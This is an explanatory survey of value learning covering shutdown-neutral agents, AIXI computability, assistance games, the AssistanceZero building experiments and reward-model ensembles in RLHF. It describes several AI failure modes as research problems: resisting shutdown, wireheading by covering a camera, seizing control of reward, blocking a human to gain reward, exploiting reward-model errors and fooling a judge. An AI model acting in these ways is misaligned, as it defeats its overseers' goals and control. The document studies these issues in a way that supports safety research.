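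The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a design that, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, needs no uncertainty about the goal. He would give the agent incomplete preferences, so that it is neutral between histories of different lengths and has no preference about being shut down sooner or later. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his aim as an agent that does not "try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button" and otherwise pursues its goals competently. But the paper drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. If designers could build Thornley's agent, a sign error in its goal would not by itself give it a reason to resist being switched off, as long as the neutrality was intact.

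## How much computation does the exact rule need?

The results on asking and deferring assume an agent that can calculate the expected utility of every option. No real machine can do this for the full rule, because it would have to search an enormous number of possible histories and weigh an enormous number of candidate utility functions. If the agent used AIXI's prior, it would also need probabilities that no program can compute.

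### Searching through histories

With 10 actions and 10 percepts, each cycle has 100 possible action-percept pairs, so 20 cycles give 100^20 = 10^40 histories. A computer that evaluated 10^18 of them per second would need about 3 × 10^14 years, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. Looking only five cycles ahead leaves 10^10 histories, which the same computer could evaluate almost instantly, but the agent would ignore any benefit that arrives later.

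The search is much smaller when many histories are interchangeable. Suppose a household robot can always see which of 50 states the house is in, the next state depends only on the current state and the robot's action, and utility is the sum of one score per cycle. The best action then depends only on the state and the number of cycles left. The robot can work backwards from the last cycle, computing only 50 × 10 × 20 = 10,000 values, one for each combination of state, action and cycle.

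A utility function over histories can rule out this method, because two histories that end in the same state may have different utilities. Sometimes adding a little information to the state fixes this. If U also depends on whether the robot has ever broken a promise, the state has to record one more fact, and 50 states become 100. But if U assigns unrelated numbers to all the histories, the robot can't in general skip any of them, because the utility of a skipped history might change its choice.

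### Counting the candidates

An agent with 2 actions and 2 percepts that lives for 10 cycles has 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible histories. Even if every utility is either 0 or 1, there are 2^1,048,576 utility functions over these histories, a number with 315,653 digits.

More computing power would not make the full set useful. If the agent considers all these functions equally likely, every history has an expected utility of 0.5. Learning that the owners approve of one history eliminates half the functions, but every other history still has an expected utility of 0.5, so somebody would have to tell the agent about each one separately. To generalise, the agent needs a prior that favours some utility functions over others, which in practice means using a restricted family of functions.

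In one such family, each utility function gives every pair of action and percept a score of 0 or 1 and adds up the scores over the agent's life. The family has only 2^4 = 16 members, and learning the four scores is enough to determine the utility of every history.

The risk is that the owners' values lie outside the family. Suppose they want the robot to vacuum on exactly one of two evenings. As in Abel and colleagues' two-state example, no utility function that adds a separate score for each evening can express this. If the two plans they want should score 1 and the other two 0, the least-squares fit gives all four plans 0.5. A robot that considers only such functions could be indifferent between the plans its owners want and the ones they don't.

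To avoid choosing a family of utility functions, designers might weight every program that computes a utility function by its length. Hutter considers such a prior for functions in general in his 2003 paper. He points out that its probabilities are "not even approximable", because no algorithm can always decide whether a program computes a given function. He instead counts every program that matches the function values observed so far. A value learner usually cannot use this method directly, because it observes evidence about U, not its values.

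### Predicting with the universal prior

AIXI's probability for a sequence of percepts is the total weight of the programs that print it. We can approximate this total by running all programs side by side and adding each program's weight once it prints the sequence. The running total only rises and approaches the right answer. But some programs take an extremely long time to print anything, and no algorithm can always tell which of them eventually will, so we never know how close the total is.

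To predict the next percept, the agent needs a ratio of such totals, which can rise or fall as the search finds more programs. Suppose the programs found so far that print 1 next have a total weight of 0.2, and those that print 0 next have a total weight of 0.1. If we ignore programs that print nothing more, the estimated probability of 1 is about 0.67. If the search then finds a program of weight 0.2 that prints 0 next, the estimate falls to 0.4.

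A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of estimates that converges to it. We can stop the program at any time and use its latest estimate, but we don't know how accurate it is. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that any ideal for a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything that isn't.

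They prove that no program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. If one could, there would be a computable environment that runs it to predict the agent's next action. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. AIXI always does what the program predicts, so it receives 0 in every cycle, and the reward it expects from continuing to do so falls towards 0. But AIXI's prior gives this environment some positive weight w, so deviating is always worth at least w. Once the value of continuing falls below w, AIXI should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices.

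Two further obstacles make limit computability harder to settle. First, if two actions have exactly the same value, their estimated values may keep swapping order forever, and the recommended action changes with them. Second, a standard definition of value for an agent that may live forever counts only the rewards in histories that never end. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, and the other gives a tiny reward but the environment continues. The standard definition favours the second action. Their alternative definition counts every reward the agent receives, whether or not the history later ends.

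A choice is near-optimal if its expected value is within a chosen margin ε of the best. Accepting near-optimal choices removes the problem of ties. A program can keep its current recommendation unless another action looks better by more than a set amount, so its recommendation eventually stops changing.

| Agent | Exactly optimal choices | Near-optimal choices |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never stops | Limit computable | Computable |
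| AIXI with a fixed lifespan | Not computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI with an endless life, counting every reward received | Not computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI with an endless life, counting only histories that never end | Not limit computable for some universal machines | Not limit computable for some universal machines |

Leike and Hutter's summary that AIXI "is not limit computable" therefore rests on the version in the last row. Their proofs leave open whether exact choices in the two rows above it are limit computable. The fixed-lifespan row describes a single program that works for every lifespan m. For any one m, the best policy is a finite table, so some program prints it, although we may be unable to find out which program.

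The first row shows that the incomputability comes mainly from prediction. An agent that knows its environment can calculate near-optimal choices by exhaustive search, given enough time. Leike and Hutter also show that the agent remains limit computable if ε shrinks towards 0 over time, at any computable rate.

These results extend beyond reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that two knowledge-seeking agents with finite horizons also have limit-computable near-optimal policies. Wyeth and Hutter consider any continuous, nonnegative utility function that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise. If a program can approximate the agent's probabilities in the same way, and the agent assumes the worst case for any missing probability, then a program can also approximate the best achievable expected utility from below. This can fail if missing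 probability is treated as the chance of death and some rewards are negative.

Wyeth and Hutter note that the theorem does not improve the result on near-optimal choices, which needs only limit computability. The theorem also does not automatically cover a value learner, whose utility function V includes P(U | h). If the agent calculates P(U | h) by Bayes' rule from universal priors, it is again a ratio whose estimates can fall as well as rise.

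Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, makes the theory computable by considering only environments written in a language where every program is certain to finish. The agent can then calculate the value of each action to any number of digits without ever revising a digit. Comparing two equal values digit by digit would never end, so Katayama adds small random amounts to the prior weights, which makes the whole calculation finish with probability 1. The restriction excludes environments that no program in the language can describe, and the agent still has to search the tree of histories.

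### AIXItl

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, limits program length to l bits and running time to t steps per cycle. He first considered an agent that averages the predictions of all environment programs within these limits and searches the tree of histories as before. For the agent with 10 actions and 10 percepts, each choice would take on the order of 10^40 × 2^l × t steps. He rejected this design because it would be guaranteed to match only other agents that search by brute force, and such agents play chess very badly in any reasonable time.

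AIXItl instead tries out complete agents, which may use any clever method that fits within the limits. Each candidate program recommends an action and estimates the future reward it will earn. AIXItl works in these steps:

1. Before its life begins, it writes out every string of a fixed length, l_P bits, and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its expected reward.
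2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs the remaining programs for t steps each. A program that has not finished by then gets an estimate of 0.
4. It takes the action recommended by the program with the highest estimate.

The proofs prevent a bad program from winning every vote by reporting an enormous number. AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. To use the method for a value learner, we would replace expected reward with the expected value of V.

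The running time per cycle is proportional to 2^l × t. With l = 100, which is about 12 characters of text, there are up to 1.3 × 10^30 programs. If each ran for one microsecond, a single choice would take 4 × 10^16 years. The preparation takes time proportional to l_P² × 2^(l_P). Hutter expects this to be much longer than the time per cycle, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

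The guarantee also has gaps. A program may choose well but be unable to justify its choices with a high estimate, or it may have no proof short enough to be on the list. The winning program can also change between cycles, so a good program may have to continue a plan that another one started. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game midway.

AIXI would need few examples to learn to decrypt RSA messages, because a short program can do this by finding the two prime factors of a large public number. However, that program is extremely slow. AIXI ignores computation time, whereas AIXItl would need an impractically long preparation.

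### Planning in a finite problem

Designers can avoid the universal prior by listing a finite number of states, actions, percepts and candidate utility functions. The problem then becomes a POMDP, in which the agent must infer the current state from observations. *Math for AI safety* mentions that an agent unsure how its world works can treat the unknown quantities as part of the hidden state. The same step works for U. Each state becomes a pair

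s = (state of the world, U)

in which the first part changes as usual and the second never does. A kitchen that is either clean or dirty, combined with three candidate utility functions, gives six states. The score in each cycle depends on both parts, but the agent must not observe it, since it would otherwise learn about U from a signal that no owner sent. Updating the probabilities of the six states by Bayes' rule then includes learning about U, and the best plan automatically includes any questions worth asking.

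POMDPs are hard to solve in general. Leike and Hutter cite earlier results that deciding whether some policy exceeds a given expected value is PSPACE-complete when the number of cycles is no larger than the size of the problem's description. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Every known method for solving these problems takes exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved that this is unavoidable. The problems remain this hard even if the agent's actions only gather information and never change the hidden state, so keeping U fixed does not by itself make planning easy.

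With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. If later rewards count for less, the agent can approximate the best value by ignoring the distant future. When each cycle counts 10% less than the one before, everything after the first 44 cycles makes up less than 1% of the total weight. But with 10 possible actions and 10 possible percepts in each cycle, 44 cycles still give 10^88 possible histories.

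These are worst cases, and evidence about values may have a simpler structure. Suppose a robot asks its owners 20 yes-or-no questions of the same kind, and each answer depends only on U. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences of answers, but the probabilities depend only on the number of yes answers, so the robot has to plan for only 21 possible beliefs.

### Assistance games as planning problems

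An assistance game seems harder, because the robot has to plan around a person who is also planning around the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a POMDP by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players. The coordinator knows only what the robot knows, so it gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each candidate utility function, such as "make two paperclips if you prefer paperclips, and two staples if you prefer staples". She knows U, so she can follow the rule, and her action gives the robot evidence about U.

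The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with U in the hidden state. Each of the coordinator's actions consists of a rule for the human and an action for the robot. Because the problem is a POMDP, the robot's best policy in the game depends only on the state of the world and the robot's current belief about U.

The drawback is the number of rules. With 10 human actions and 20 candidate utility functions, there are 10^20 rules. If the robot also has 10 actions, the coordinator has 10^21 options in every cycle.

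In 2018, Malik and colleagues showed how to find the best solution without listing the rules. Their method relies on the human knowing U and seeing the state of the world. Once we fix the robot's plan, including its response to each thing she might do, we can find her best action under each candidate separately. With 20 candidates and 10 actions, that takes 200 comparisons for each robot plan instead of 10^20. The method also works when she is only noisily rational. The saving is exponential in the number of candidates and let them solve larger games than before. However, the robot still has to solve a POMDP.

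The reduction assumes that the human and the robot both follow the coordinator's solution. Real people have not agreed to do this, so a robot that expects it of them may misinterpret their actions.

### When the average is enough

Planning becomes much simpler if the agent can learn nothing more about U. Suppose also that the probabilities of the candidates are the same in every world the agent might bring about. The value learner's rule then reduces to

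a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_w P(w | history so far, a_k) × Ū(w), where Ū(w) = Σ_U P(U) × U(w)

The agent can calculate the average utility function Ū once and plan as if Ū were the true utility function. The hidden state then no longer includes U, so if the agent can see the rest of the state, the problem is no longer a POMDP. In the assistance game with paperclips and staples, the robot used this shortcut when it estimated a paperclip's value at 0.75 and then decided what to make.

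For another example, take a robot that can vacuum or mop and has three candidates.

| Candidate | Probability | Vacuum | Mop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | −10 | 4 |
| Thrifty | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
| Average Ū | | 2 | 5.2 |

The robot mops, although the most probable candidate prefers vacuuming.

The condition about worlds fails in the sealed lunch box example, because the box's contents always match the guest's taste. The robot therefore has to average within each world there, as V does.

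The shortcut can also lose utility if the agent could still learn something, because Ū assigns no value to questions. To find an upper limit on this loss, suppose the robot could learn U without losing any utility. It would then vacuum under "clean" and mop under the other two, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.2. Learning about U can therefore add at most 2 to the 5.2 it already expects. If this limit is small compared with the utility lost by asking and planning, the robot loses little by using the average.

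### The exact rule as a standard

A rule that nobody can carry out can still define the right choice. Perfect play in chess is defined exactly by a complete search of the game. No computer has finished that search, but players can use the definition to check positions with few pieces left. In his 2012 overview, Hutter similarly describes AIXI as a "gold standard" for practical programs. We can also apply the exact rule to small problems such as Cake or Death, where we can calculate the right answer and see which simplification makes an agent refuse to ask.

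Limit computability is a weak test of a standard's usefulness because it doesn't bound how long the estimates take to become accurate. Hutter calls the convergence "extremely slow" and of no direct practical use. Near-optimality is also a weak guarantee when an outcome could be disastrous. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, an agent allowed to fall up to 0.01 short of the best expected utility may accept nearly a 1% chance of the worst outcome in place of the best one.

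The theorems about ideal agents may not hold for agents that approximate the rule. Free information never lowers expected utility for an agent that thinks instantly, but a robot that needs an hour to work out what an answer implies may do better without asking. A realistic agent keeps its utility function because it correctly predicts the consequences of changing it, but an agent that searches only part of the tree may miss those consequences.

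An agent can still wirehead when the exact rule is intractable. It can discover that covering its camera raises its score without searching 10^40 histories. It only has to compare this trick with whatever plans it has found that do the intended task, and a limited search may well find the trick first.

*Math for AI safety* calls the assumption of unlimited computing "a serious drawback" of treating agents as utility maximisers. It describes an alternative from neuroscience, active inference, in which an agent approximates the exact Bayesian answer with the closest belief from a simple family. The agent also values information directly, one step ahead, instead of working out everything it might later do with that information. This greatly reduces planning, but the agent may seek information irrelevant to what its owners want.

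## What approximations have been built, and how did they behave?

To build a working system, researchers have to replace every part of the value learner's rule that would take too long to compute. They need a manageable set of candidate utility functions, a fast way to assign probabilities, and a search that covers only a few of the possible futures. Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first practical agent modelled directly on AIXI (*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2009). Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant for a Minecraft-like building game (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained a small language model on the scores of ten learned models of human preference (*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, 2025).

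| System | Candidate utility functions | Probabilities | Search | Learns values while acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veness and colleagues | None, only a reward | A mixture of simple predictors of percepts | Sampled futures | No |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | About 10^400 possible houses | A neural network's predictions | Sampled futures, guided by the network | Yes, which house the person wants |
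| Banerjee and colleagues | Ten reward models | Equal weights | Trial and error during training | No |

### An approximation of AIXI

Veness and colleagues replaced AIXI's environment programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all the trees up to a chosen depth, at most 96 bits in their tests, giving simpler trees more weight. The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, simulating one possible future at a time with percepts drawn from its own predictions and gradually concentrating on the actions that have turned out best.

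One test problem resembles the question of when to ask. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door scores −100 and opening the other scores 10. Listening scores −1 and indicates the right door 85% of the time. After the agent listens once, opening the more promising door scores 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. If listening again indicates the same door, the agent can be 97% sure, and opening the door scores about 6.7 on average. The agent had to discover these rules. It came close to the best possible average score after 25,000 cycles of experience, using 25,000 simulations and about 11 seconds for each choice.

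It also came close to the best possible results on seven other small problems, including a simplified form of poker. In a version of Pacman where it could see only its immediate surroundings, it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when it could eat them.

The agent planned at most 12 cycles ahead, so it could not account for any benefit of information that came later than that. Veness and colleagues therefore had it choose some actions at random while it was learning. They also considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still uses this design as the comparison for a newer computable agent. The design's main gap as an approximation of value learning is that it has no candidate utility functions. The agent maximises the reward it receives, so it would have an incentive to take control of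 that reward if it could find a way within its short horizon.

### A building game with 10^400 goals

Laidlaw and colleagues set out to solve an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one utility function that only the human knows. Earlier studies used games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In the new game, a person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores 1, and each incorrect one scores −1. The houses come from a collection that people had built in Minecraft, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

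An exact belief would need a probability for each of about 10^400 houses. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network that takes the history as input and predicts, separately for each position, the probability of each of the ten possible contents. This takes 11,000 numbers (1,100 positions × 10 contents), but it doesn't capture how the blocks in different positions depend on each other. If a wall is equally likely to be all brick or all wood, the network gives brick and wood a probability of 0.5 each at every position in the wall, just as it would if the two were mixed at random.

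The omission does no harm when the assistant scores a single action, because the total score is a sum over positions. Suppose the network gives a position a probability of 0.8 of being stone and 0.2 of staying empty. Placing stone there is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average, which is the value learner's inner sum applied to one block. Once the person has placed a few bricks, the network can use the longer history to raise the probability of brick along the whole wall.

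The same network also predicts the person's next action, suggests promising actions for the assistant and estimates the score still to come. The assistant uses these predictions in a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. In each simulation, the search picks an action for the assistant, samples one for the person, computes the new state of the grid and uses the network to update its prediction of the house. The search can therefore partly account for what the assistant would learn as it acts.

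Training took about 8 million simulated steps. The researchers knew the right house in every game, so they could correct the network's predictions directly.

### Simulated people

An assistant that trains in simulation needs a simulated person whom it can help. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried models of people who choose actions to maximise their score. One was close to the noisily rational model common in inverse reinforcement learning. These models predicted real players' actions poorly. The models completed at least 96% of a house in five minutes, whereas real people completed 42%. Assistants trained with these models also did worst when tested with other simulated people.

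Models that imitated recordings of five real players predicted individual actions much better but built too slowly, finishing at best 18% of a house in five minutes. Adding a tree search raised this to 44%, close to the real players' figure. An agent that assumed noisy rationality would therefore have had the wrong P(b | U), the probability of a person's action given what they want, even in a game where every player's goal was a known blueprint.

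### Comparison with other training methods

The researchers compared AssistanceZero with three alternatives. The first was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a network towards actions that earned more reward, without planning ahead. The second was an assistant trained to predict what a person would do next, much as code-completion tools predict what a programmer will type. The third was the same assistant, trained further to imitate an expert human helper. The table gives average results on houses not used in training.

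| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Imitation only | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Imitation only | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation with search | None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Imitation with search | Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
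| Imitation with search | Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

PPO probably failed because most blocks the assistant places early in training are wrong, so it learns from the reward to build nothing and never learns to infer the goal. The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

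Two further tests show where AssistanceZero's advantage came from. Without the network's memory of earlier steps, the assistant's contribution fell to about zero, so it evidently depended on learning about the goal from the history. Switching off the tree search after training made no difference, because the search had helped train the network to choose equally well without it.

The comparison with imitation was uneven because the imitating assistant learned to help from nine recorded sessions, whereas AssistanceZero practised for millions of steps against the true blueprints. The researchers also did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots, because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge in isolation. Their results therefore don't show that assistance games are better than that method.

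### The study with human users

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order varied between participants, who did not know which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others that were wrong in the same way.

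This is value learning in the formal sense, since the assistant keeps revising its belief about the goal while it acts. It also cannot manipulate what it learns, because the blueprint is fixed before the game begins. But the game lacks much of what makes the general problem hard. A correct block is worth 1 under every candidate goal, so the candidates already share a common scale. The value criterion is the blueprint itself, and the researchers could check the network's guesses against it. The assistant learned what to expect by training on a collection of houses, so it might be of little use for building other structures, such as bridges.

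The assistant also plans using a fixed model of the person, which does not adapt to the assistant, and it cannot ask questions. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%, so a reward more than 60 steps away counts for less than a twentieth of its full value, although games can last up to 1,500 steps. The game has no off switch and no score display to tamper with, so the experiment does not test the claims about deference or wireheading.

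### Several reward models for one language model

Developers of language models usually train a reward model, a network that scores any response, on people's choices between pairs of responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. If this training goes too far, the language model produces responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

One remedy is to train several reward models and treat them as candidate utility functions. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining their scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

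combined score = −c × log(average of e^(−U_i/c))

where U_i is the score from reward model i. When c is very large, the formula gives the plain average, and when c is close to 0, it gives the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give response A a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, while all ten give response B 0.5.

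| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Formula with c = 1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | B |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.28 | 0.50 | B |
| Lowest score | −1 | 0.50 | B |

A value learner that considered the ten models equally probable would average their scores and choose A. If its probabilities were right, it would have no reason to be more cautious. The case for caution is that a few networks trained on similar data are a poor substitute for a full set of candidates, and that training pushes the language model towards unfamiliar responses, where the networks' scores are least reliable. Hahami and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments by Coste and colleagues, the cautious rules reduced exploitation of the reward models' errors. But taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the reward models are few or too alike.

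Banerjee and colleagues tested a different cautious rule. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models still scored the same response very differently. Standard training subtracts a penalty for making a response more probable than it was in the original language model. Banerjee and colleagues multiplied this penalty by the variance of the ten scores, so the language model changes less when the scores vary more. With the simplest settings, the best policy multiplies a response's original probability by e^(average score/variance), before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. For an average score of 1, that factor is 7.4 if the variance is 0.5 and 1.6 if the variance is 2.

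GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained 80 times with the standard penalty and 80 times with the new one. A larger reward model, not used in training, stood in for the true reward.

| | Standard penalty | Penalty scaled by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average true score | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance between runs | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Runs that ended below the original model | 29% | 5% |

Using the uncertainty made a bad result much rarer but made no statistically significant difference to the average result. The method also reduced the risk of a bad result by 5 to 29 percentage points in six further tests on larger language models. In those tests, however, the researchers made the errors by adding random noise to a score they defined as true, so the errors could not include a mistake shared by all the reward models.

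Ensembles also require a lot of computation, which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls "prohibitive" for large models that keep generating new responses during training. It proposes a single reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the uncertainty into one model that explains each score by a few hidden factors, and report that this substantially reduces the exploitation of errors. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several such methods and found that the best one varied from case to case. It measured only the quality of the reward models and did not train language models on them.

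### Errors that every reward model shares

If all the reward models overrate long answers, they will agree about a long bad answer, and a rule that looks for disagreement will find nothing wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this matters. Let each of J models have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between their errors. The variance of the error in their average score is then

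σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, ten models reduce the variance to 0.55σ², and a hundred reduce it only to 0.505σ². A hundred such models are therefore slightly worse than two with independent errors.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared part of the error cannot be determined from the scores alone, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. This resembles the earlier result that many utility functions fit the same human behaviour. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the quality lost by choosing the best-scoring of K responses grows with the square root of log K, so going from 10 responses to 1,000 raises the limit by about 70%. To detect a shared error, designers need a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, and preferably two that work differently, such as an exact checker and a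 separate judge.

In a 2022 study cited by Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which comparisons people would judge, much as an ideal agent would use the value of information. This worked no better than choosing at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error.

Banerjee and colleagues built a system that finishes learning about values before the language model acts. They fix the reward models, then train the language model, and nothing a user says later changes any candidate's weight. The finished model behaves like an agent whose utility function is a fixed compromise among the candidates. It maintains no estimate of values that a user's answer could improve, so the training creates no incentive for clarifying questions.

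### Learning values during a conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models through assistance games instead. The actions would be messages, and the goals would come from a large collection of task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was done. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less by fooling the user, since the judge would know the task, but the assistant might still gain by fooling the judge.

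*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) objects that an assistance game needs one fixed goal from a list written in advance, while a user's goals may emerge or change during the conversation. Its method allows any goal that words can express, but this makes exact inference intractable. Allowing goals to change also makes rigging a concern again, because the assistant's own messages may help to change them.

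*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) stays closer to the original game. It describes the user's intention in ordinary language and fixes a model of how users with each intention would reply, which again turns the game into a POMDP. In its tests, the assistant's model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user, because a real assistant would never have an exact model of its user.
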